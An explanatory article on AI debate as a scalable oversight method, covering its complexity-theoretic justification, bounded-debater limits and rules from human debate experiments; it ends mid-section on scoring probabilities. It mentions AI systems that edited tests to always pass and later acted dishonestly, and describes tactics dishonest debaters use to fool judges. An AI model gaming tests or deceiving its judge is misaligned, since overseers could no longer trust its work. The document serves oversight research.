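# AI Debate, Its Complexity-Theoretic Justification and the Obfuscated Arguments Problem

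## Judging answers one cannot check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems do not, and much of the later theoretical work tries to get a similar guarantee for debaters with limited computing power.

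### The problem of supervision

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. In a third group, a person cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw in the answer is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its objections may have flaws of their own, which somebody would have to point out in turn. In debate, two systems take turns raising such objections.

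The wider research problem is usually called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a limited overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources than the system uses.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several defensible options, and must follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge from the finished paper whether the agent did all this well. Mistakes in supervision can also affect behavior beyond the supervised task. AI systems that learn to program in slightly faulty training environments often find cheats, such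 as editing the tests so that they always pass, and some of these systems have then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Mathematicians faced a large case of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. A day later, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People have to check the rest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems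 and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

Writers on agent foundations, which studies what it means for a reasoner to have goals and act on them, call the general problem robust delegation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. The first agent has to work out how far to trust the successor, while the successor has to respect the goals of an agent that is inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Their list of subproblems includes learning the first agent's values, getting the successor to accept correction, and informed oversight, which is roughly the job of judging a more capable agent's work. Debate is an approach to informed oversight. It can help a judge decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show what goals the system has, since a system with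 almost any goal may tell the truth if the truth wins debates. A true answer also doesn't make the whole exchange safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater could establish the right claim and still steer how the judge reads the evidence or decides later questions.

### The debate game

In the simplest version two agents, Alice and Bob, compete to convince a human judge. Irving and colleagues lay the game out in five steps:

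1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, for instance to favour the agent who said the most useful true thing. The debate is mainly a training signal, so once training has finished, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. To save human time, a second model can be trained to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates.

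Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans towards Alaska instead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge first feels sure, because the judge felt sure of Bali before thinking of the passport, and could have felt sure of Alaska before learning about the expedited service.

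The agents in this exchange follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and an agent that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This rule makes sense for training, where the aim is to reward the agent that opened with the best answer, though it would be odd in a conversation between friends. All possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and the hope is that a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence about the whole. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch one game between two professionals, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

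In the vacation debate, each agent proposes its own answer. A protocol is the set of rules for who may say what, in which order, and how the judge scores the debate. Most later protocols give the agents fixed roles, in which Alice proposes and defends an answer and Bob challenges it.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The rules give some reason to believe this. If Alice makes ten arguments, Bob needs to expose a flaw in only one of them. A lie also has to be consistent with the other evidence. In one of their examples, the agents can see a photograph of a cat that the judge cannot, and the lying agent claims that it shows a dog. When the honest agent points to the cat's green eye, the liar calls it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it.

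If the claim holds, it is reasonable to hope that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. It is also reasonable to hope that ordinary training methods could find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

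The claim has to be tested empirically, and the 2018 evidence for it was thin. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels and used it as the judge. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players who saw the whole image then took turns uncovering pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not. Neither player could fake a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence but not invented evidence. People played a version with cats and dogs, but only in informal trials.

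The claim also depends on the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a lie that fits the judge's beliefs may be easy to tell and hard to correct. Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* analyzes a variant of the game in which an agent gains one point for convincingly defeating the previous argument and loses two if the other side defeats its own. Under this scoring, calling out a lie raises an agent's expected score only if a successful refutation is more than twice as likely as a successful dishonest reply to it. For a general argument, the easiest lie therefore has to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. The factor of two comes from his scoring, but the same worry applies to other versions, because lies differ in difficulty and training will push an agent toward the easy ones.

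### Complexity classes

To prove results about debate, theorists replace the human judge with an algorithm. They measure a question by its length *n*, the number of symbols it takes to write down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications. Trying every string of *n* zeros and ones takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. At *n* = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while *n*² is 10,000. Polynomial time is a generous model of what a judge can do, since it includes algorithms that take *n*⁵⁰ steps.

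Five classes of yes-or-no questions come up in the theory of debate.

- P holds the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Whether a given number is prime is one of them.
- NP holds the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is whether a 600-digit number has a divisor, other than 1, below some given 200-digit number: anyone who holds such a divisor can show it with one division, though nobody knows a fast way to find it.
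- MA is short for Merlin-Arthur, after a wizard who writes a proof and a king who checks it. It differs from NP in that the polynomial-time judge may use random numbers and may err with a small probability. Take a long algebraic expression and ask whether some choice of zeros and ones for half of its letters makes it cancel to zero whatever the other letters stand for; Merlin writes down the choice, and Arthur puts random numbers in for the other letters and looks at whether the result is zero.
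- PSPACE holds the questions that a computer can decide with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, however long it takes. Whether the first player can force a win in Go with a cap on the number of moves is such a question, because a computer can work through the possible games one at a time and never has to store them all.
- NEXP holds the questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, with exponential time to check it. An example is whether three colours suffice for a network of 2ⁿ points, with no two linked points alike, when a short program specifies the links; the proof is a list of 2ⁿ colours.

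Each class contains the ones before it. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, but nobody has even proved that the two differ.

Irving and colleagues use these classes to compare kinds of supervision. A judge who answers questions directly can decide problems in P. A judge who checks the answer of one AI system can decide problems in NP. This relies on a fact that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." If a second AI system can object, and the two have a polynomial number of turns, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

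### Winning strategies

That last result assumes optimal play, in which each side always makes the move that does best against the other side's best replies. Noughts and crosses, for example, always ends in a draw under optimal play. Debate is also a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and the second player's is one minus that probability. These payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how either player should play.

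A good protocol is both complete and sound. Completeness means that if Alice's answer is correct, she can win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. If Alaska really is the best destination, for example, she can answer every objection. Soundness means that if her answer is wrong, perhaps because Bali is better, Bob can defeat it with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does. A protocol needs both properties, since a judge who always sided with Alice would give perfect completeness but no soundness.

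A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any alternative no matter how the opponent plays. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is dominant. Optimal play is a weaker requirement, since it only has to hold up against an opponent who also plays well. Li and colleagues want honesty to be dominant for both debaters, partly because they consider training towards a dominant strategy much more stable than training towards an equilibrium where Bob's winning reply depends, perhaps in a complicated way, on what Alice is doing.

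### Unlimited and bounded debaters

The 2018 theorem limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. A debater with unlimited computing power can always find, for example, the best move in a game or the one bad step in a billion-line proof. A bounded debater is an algorithm with limited computation, usually polynomial time, though the polynomial may be much larger than the judge's. Every AI system that could be built is bounded. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

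Whether Bob's computing power is limited matters most for soundness. An unlimited Bob can defeat a wrong answer whenever a refutation exists, but a bounded Bob also has to find the refutation. Suppose the only way to refute Alice's wrong answer is to name the prime factors of a thousand-digit number. The judge could check the factors by multiplying them, so an unlimited Bob would name them and win. A bounded Bob knows no method that would find them in time, even with every ordinary computer on Earth, so the wrong answer would stand.

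Irving and colleagues asked for debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they proposed having one model play both sides. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that equal strength is not enough when the debaters have limited computing power, because Alice may offer an argument with a flaw that neither of them can find. A guarantee that applies to real systems therefore has to limit the honest debater's computing time as well as the judge's. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires the debater who argues for the correct answer to have a higher expected payoff than the other, even when its own strategy has to run within a fixed time.

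## How a debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide PSPACE

Irving and colleagues reach their theorem by starting with a judge who works alone and then adding debate moves. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. As the number of moves grows, the class of questions the judge can decide grows too, even though the judge gets no stronger.

### One move at a time

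Suppose a computer chip has 1,000 logic gates and 100 input wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. The judge can determine whether the chip outputs 1 on one particular input by working through the gates, so this question is in P. In machine learning, this corresponds to supervised learning, where a model learns to copy answers that the judge can produce.

The next question is whether the chip outputs 1 on any input at all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, too many to try, but if Alice names one that works, the judge only has to run the chip once to check it. Irving and colleagues write this as ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some move x by Alice makes the judge H return 1 on question q. Questions of this form make up NP. They correspond to reinforcement learning, where a model proposes something the judge could not have found and the judge scores it.

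Deciding whether some chip with only 900 gates gives the same output as this one on every input is harder. Alice can submit a design, but without Bob the judge would have to compare the two chips on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs before trusting it. If the chips differ on any input, Bob can name one, and the judge runs both chips on it. The formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has a move x such that the judge returns 1 for every reply y by Bob. Such questions form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes with P at level zero and NP at level one.

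Each additional move raises the debate by one level, so a debate with ten alternating moves decides the questions at level ten. Complexity theorists believe that every level is larger than the one below, but proving this would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done. If the number of moves can grow as any fixed power of the question's length *n*, the debate no longer corresponds to a fixed level and can decide any question in PSPACE.

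### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many moves, gives the right answer.

The proof takes only a couple of lines, because it relies on a textbook fact about quantified formulas. A quantified formula is a statement about variables that can be true or false, with a prefix that goes through the variables in order. The sign ∃ in the prefix means that some value of the variable has to work, and ∀ means that both values have to work. For example:

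∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (z differs from y)

This formula is true. Setting x to true satisfies the first bracket, and setting z to the opposite of y satisfies the second. The order of the prefix matters. With the same two brackets after ∃x ∃z ∀y, the formula is false, because z must be chosen before y, and y can then be given the same value as z.

One can read such a formula as a game in which the players ∃ and ∀ take turns setting the variables, in order. Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity*, calls it the formula game. By a standard result, a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any PSPACE question into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. In the debate, Alice, who says yes, sets the ∃ variables, and Bob sets the ∀ variables. The judge translates the question, substitutes the values they chose, and checks whether the result is true.

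The debater who is right can always win. If the formula is true and starts with ∃, at least one value of the first variable leaves a true formula, and Alice picks that value. If the next variable has a ∀, both of its values leave a true formula, so Bob's choice cannot make it false. This continues until every variable has a value, and the judge evaluates the formula and finds it true. If the formula is false, no choice by Alice can make it true, and at each of his turns Bob can pick a value that keeps it false.

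Debates of this kind also cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) proves the general version of this result. A computer can determine who wins under optimal play by going through every possible debate in turn. With 100 moves of one bit each there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, but the computer needs to store only the current one and, for each move in it, the results for the alternatives already checked. It runs the judge at the end of each debate, records the verdict and reuses the workspace for the next. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. With open moves and a polynomial-time judge, debate therefore decides exactly PSPACE, and only different rules can take it further, for instance to NEXP.

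### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

The judge in this proof sees very little: a single path through the tree of possible debates, from the root to one leaf.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a strategy as a part of the tree of possible debates. Alice's strategy fixes one reply to everything Bob might say, so it keeps one branch at each of her turns and every branch at his. If 50 of the 100 one-bit moves are hers, her strategy leaves 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) of the 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Bob's strategy keeps one branch at each of his turns and every branch at hers, so the two strategies share exactly one path, which is the debate that takes place.

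If Alice's answer is correct, she has a strategy that wins on all 10¹⁵ paths. If it is wrong, every strategy she has loses on at least one path, and Bob's task is to find such a path. When Alice wins, the judge therefore learns that Bob looked for a losing path and did not find one. The strength of this evidence depends entirely on how well Bob can search, so a win over a weak opponent is almost no evidence about the other paths.

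Following one path keeps a debate short, but some arguments seem to need their full length because each step builds on the one before. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice state what the first half of the argument establishes and Bob choose which half to dispute.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the primes below some limit. If the limit is 16, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the correct count is 6. Suppose Alice claims 7.

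The judge asks Alice to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 7, which the judge can check with one addition. The true counts are 4 and 2, and since those add up to 6, at least one of her counts must be false. Bob picks a false one, and the debate continues with that half alone.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
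|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else. If she had opened with 5 and 2, the debate would have moved into the lower half and ended at a number such as 4 or 6. If she had opened with 6 and 1, both counts would have been false and Bob could have picked either. Wherever she puts the error, it stays in the disputed range, which keeps shrinking until it contains one number. If she had originally claimed 6, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to attack.

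Debate saves the judge little work for 16 numbers but far more for larger ranges. There are roughly 1.9 × 10²⁸ primes below 2¹⁰⁰, and counting them by checking each number in turn would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tests. A debate about the count takes 100 rounds, in which the judge hears 200 counts of at most 31 digits, does 100 additions and tests one number.

Faster ways to count primes exist, and the best one that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps for numbers of *n* bits, or about 10¹⁵ for the range up to 2¹⁰⁰. For the range up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, while the debate grows only to 1,000 rounds. The protocol moves all of the counting from the judge to the debaters. They still have to do it because an honest Alice needs the true counts, and Bob needs to know which count is false when Alice is dishonest.

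With halving, any question about a statistic, even the average of a list of measurements, takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A million measurements take 20 rounds. The debaters also need to refer to each subset in a way a human judge can understand, which is easy for ranges of numbers but may be hard for a pile of interview transcripts.

### Long simulations

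The same method works for a very long computation. A short example starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number, adds one, and keeps the last two digits. The sequence is 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, 1, 2, 5, 26, so the correct value after eight steps is 26.

Suppose Alice claims that the value after eight steps is 27. The judge asks for the value after four steps. She correctly answers 30, so the error must be in the second half, and Bob disputes that half. When the judge asks for the value after six steps, she correctly answers 2, and Bob again disputes the later half. When the judge asks for the value after seven steps, she correctly answers 5, so Bob disputes the last step. The judge only has to compute 5² + 1 = 26 to see that Alice's claim is false. If she had answered 6 for the seventh value, Bob would have disputed the step from 2 to 6, and she would have lost there.

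A debate over eight steps of computation takes three rounds, and one over 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100. Each state of the computation has to be small enough to write down, but the number of steps can be exponential. The rule for each step also has to be deterministic, because if steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes that suit her and the protocol no longer works.

This also explains the textbook fact behind Theorem 1. A computer with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different memory contents. If it returns to one of them, it loops forever, so a computation that finishes does so within about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Any PSPACE question is therefore a question about a long deterministic simulation with a small state. We can write "the machine gets from state A to state B" as a quantified formula by saying that there exists a midpoint state such that, for both halves of the computation, the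 machine gets from the start of that half to its end. Each halving adds one ∃ and one ∀, and the length of the formula stays polynomial.

### Alternating machines and competing provers

The mathematics in Theorem 1 is much older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer developed it in two 1976 conference papers and a joint 1981 article. They studied the alternating machine, an idealised computer that can branch in two ways. At an existential step it accepts if at least one possible continuation accepts, and at a universal step it accepts only if all of them do. One can read this as a game in which one player chooses at the existential steps and an opponent chooses at the universal ones. The machine accepts when the first player has a winning strategy.

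Chandra and colleagues proved that the questions such a machine answers in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. To show that it can answer every question in PSPACE, they have it guess the middle of the computation and then check both halves, as in the example above. If the original computation uses S cells of memory, there are about S halvings, and each requires writing out a midpoint of about S symbols, so the whole check takes about S² steps. A debate about a computation with 1,000 cells of memory would take roughly a million symbols. Chandra and colleagues also proved that machines with a fixed number of alternations correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, the same levels that Irving and colleagues work up through.

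In a separate line of work, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced games in which a judge exchanges private messages with two provers who have unlimited computing power and argue for opposite answers. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that with one round of messages, such a judge can again decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

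Games with two provers get their extra power from privacy, because a judge who questions the provers separately can ask one of them something the other doesn't know about. If both provers see every message and every coin the judge tosses, these games are limited to PSPACE, according to the catalogue entry *Class Description*. In the 2018 debate protocol both debaters see everything, which helps them answer each other but also keeps the protocol at PSPACE. A second debater isn't strictly necessary to reach PSPACE, since a single prover can convince a judge who asks random questions.

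### Amplification

Irving and colleagues came across debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions. The AI system answers those, the person combines the answers, and the system trains on the result. The improved system can then help with harder questions.

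To count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by amplification, the person would ask how many primes are in each half of the range and add the two numbers. The system's answer for each half would come from earlier training on quarters, and so on down to single numbers. This is the same tree as in the debate, with 100 levels. Amplification trains the system on questions throughout the tree, while in a debate Bob chooses one path through it.

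Debate matches the description of PSPACE as the class of questions that a game of polynomial length can settle, and amplification matches its description as the class that a recursion of polynomial depth can settle. In theory, then, the two methods should have similar power. Irving and colleagues call the equivalence approximate because debate gives feedback on a whole game and usually relies on reinforcement learning, while amplification gives feedback on each step and in its easiest versions uses supervised learning.

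Debate and amplification differ mainly in who asks the questions. Suppose a traveller wants the best of 1,000 destinations and can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if he can, so two moves are enough. In amplification, the traveller has to split the list in half repeatedly and compare the best from each half, which takes ten levels. In general, amplification needs a person who can think of the right subquestions, and there may be too many candidates for a person to pick from. Training a second system to ask the questions that best expose errors can remove this disadvantage, but that system would have the same role as Bob.

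Both methods also make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and amplification in its usual form assumes that lying is harder than questioning the lie when a human asks the questions.

### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a transcript of a million symbols, which a human has no time to do. Irving and colleagues noted that, in theory, a judge who sees only three statements at a time, out of a hundred, can still decide all of PSPACE. But they suspected that people would judge worse this way.

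Condon and colleagues had gone much further in 1995. They imagined two candidates debating before a voter who has time for only a few sound bites. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can read the question, toss a number of coins proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, and use them to pick which bits of the debate to read. The number of bits is fixed, however long the debate is. Voters of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The candidates write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many positions, so a few random samples are likely to catch it. When the candidate defending the correct answer plays well, the voter is always right if that answer is yes, and errs with probability at most one half if it is no. Reading a few more samples reduces this error.

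Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study what a judge can decide without tossing coins. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly under optimal play. Unlike Condon and colleagues, they count bits read from the question as well as from the debate. Their main theorem is that O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant times log *n*, are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length table of advice, which may depend on the question's length but not on the question itself.

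To see why so few bits are enough, start with an ordinary debate. At the end, the judge would normally run the algorithm H on the transcript. Any such algorithm can take the form of a circuit with polynomially many gates, and the judge can hand the job of running it to the debaters:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
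3. The judge reads Bob's number, then the output Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination. With *m* gates, Bob's number takes log₂ *m* bits and the gate takes three more, so the judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. Cross-examination works directly on any problem that has a small circuit, and the judge reads far fewer bits than in the more obvious method, where the debaters walk down the circuit from the output to an input. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that walk takes up to 1,001 bits.

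The judge must read at least about log *n* bits. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, as it does when the question is whether a string contains an even number of ones, those positions must include all *n* bits of the question. Even a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log *n* − 3 bits. This doesn't contradict the result about the busy voter, who could read the question for free.

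The theorem implies that if the judge must read at least log *n* + 6 bits to decide some problem in NP, that problem needs circuits with at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound that anyone has proved for a specific problem in NP is about 5*n* gates, so proving that debate needs even log *n* + 6 bits for such a problem would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a question of a million bits the judge needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum. The number their method uses depends on the size of the judge's circuit. It is 43 if the circuit has *n*² gates and 63 if it has *n*³, both still tiny compared with the length of the question.

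Applying the result to people is harder. Alice has to write out every step of the judge's reasoning and Bob has to find the faulty one, which assumes that both know exactly how the judge works. That is reasonable for a published algorithm, but nobody has a complete description of a human judge, or a readable one of a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such judges among their open problems, along with debaters whose computing power is limited. The theorem is good evidence that the judge's reading time is not the main obstacle to debate, at least when the debaters can do everything else perfectly.

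### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 limits the judge's time but assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters even in the prime example. With 1,000-bit numbers, an honest Alice would need something like 10¹⁵⁰ steps to find the counts she has to report, and Bob would need about as many to know which one to dispute.

The result also assumes optimal play. Suppose Bob picks a false count 99% of the time. If he ever picks a true count, the debate moves to a range that Alice has counted correctly, and she wins. Over 100 rounds, his chance of always picking a false count is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice wins with her false answer in almost two debates out of three. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will at least try to be honest and convincing, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

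The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose a judge handles every number correctly except 91, which is 7 × 13 but which the judge takes for a prime. There are 31 primes below 128. Alice claims 32, and at every split she gives the true count for the half without 91 and one too many for the half with it. Bob picks the false count each time, which takes him to 91 after seven rounds, where the judge rules for Alice. If Alice honestly claimed 31, she would lose, because Bob could steer towards 91 and the judge would think she had missed a prime. Checking numbers at random would run into this mistake about once in 128 tries, but two strong debaters run into it every time because one of them is looking for it. The theorem therefore needs more than a judge who is right on average, and human judges are not even reliably right on average about hard questions.

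Irving and colleagues offer their complexity results only as analogies. They use them to suggest that, in principle, the strength of the models and people's ability to train them may limit debate, rather than how much a human judge can understand. Their list of future work begins with a richer theory in which judges make errors and debaters have limited computing power.

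## Rules added after debates between people

A team at OpenAI ran debates between people to find out how a determined liar behaves in front of a human judge. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving did the first part in the second half of 2019, and Barnes and Christiano continued it with contractors in 2020. Experts on a subject stood in for advanced AI systems, and non-experts stood in for the human supervisors. If experts can reliably fool the judges under some set of rules, an AI system trained under the same rules will probably learn to do it too.

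### Physics puzzles and the people who judged them

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe a debate between two people who both understand a problem. One honestly defends the right answer, while the other defends a clearly worse one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.

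The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because judges had to deal with concepts they found confusing. Good questions were hard to find. One about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily explain why.

At first, workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read transcripts in which the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. They dropped this plan because the workers hurried, and because debates still didn't work reliably with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The new target was for judges to choose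 correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. From then on, the researchers mostly tested the rules among themselves. They ran debates, looked for a trick that beat the honest debater, changed the rules to stop it, and started again.

By the end of 2020 the researchers were choosing judges more carefully. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that workers from another platform had judged badly, partly through inattention. Candidates had to answer all five questions correctly in a critical reasoning test. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the much harder debate problems would still be hard for them. A separate person, who saw neither the debate nor the answer, settled questions about what a problem's wording meant. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes also advertised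 for people good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round.

The team published its target but did not report how often judges met it under any version of the rules. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had done, and described it as fiddling around with people who played the game strategically. One successful trick is enough to show that a set of rules has a flaw, so the debates are good evidence about the tricks but much weaker evidence that the remedies work.

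### Keeping the debate on one point

The dishonest debaters' simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then raised another question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, and the debaters often ended up repeating their most convincing points.

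Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, and each supports their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater who accepts an objection has to add it to their own argument, and one who rejects it has to be ready to defend that choice. The next round covers only one of the rejected objections. When the debate reaches its last round, or no rejected objection remains, the judge decides the remaining narrow dispute, and its winner wins the whole debate. Both sides have to build their own case because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a persuasive false argument.

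The judge also assumes that at least one debater never lies. A debater clearly caught lying therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. This assumption will often be false, but that doesn't affect optimal play. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, neither debater gains by lying. The assumption could still cause problems in training, because a system that starts out dishonest may get no reward for becoming slightly more honest.

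A debater can also mislead using only true claims. Suppose Alice wants the judge to believe that ice floating in a tub raises the water level when it melts. She says that melting ice adds liquid water to the tub, and that pouring water into a tub raises its level. Bob has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given the questions and answers in that round. Bob can choose to debate that question and explain that the floating ice already displaced as much water as it adds by melting. They also stopped asking whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers was better, because some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald", have no clear truth value.

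The debaters are better placed than the judge to choose the topic of each new round, because they know where the mistakes are and a judge who doesn't understand the subject would be guessing. But if the rules let a randomly picked debater choose, a dishonest one can bring back the same question whenever they are picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, since a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

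The remedy was to have both debaters say, after each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. Suppose choosing takes one point and a win earns twenty. If Alice's count of the primes below 128 is wrong, Bob can give up seven points to reach a number she has miscounted and recover them by winning. If her count is right, he will never find a mistake, however many points he gives up.

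### Scoring probabilities

Debaters often can't be certain, so the rules have to let them state probabilities. But training debaters to win as often as possible would then teach them to exaggerate. Suppose Bob honestly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever put the higher probability on the actual outcome, Alice wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time.

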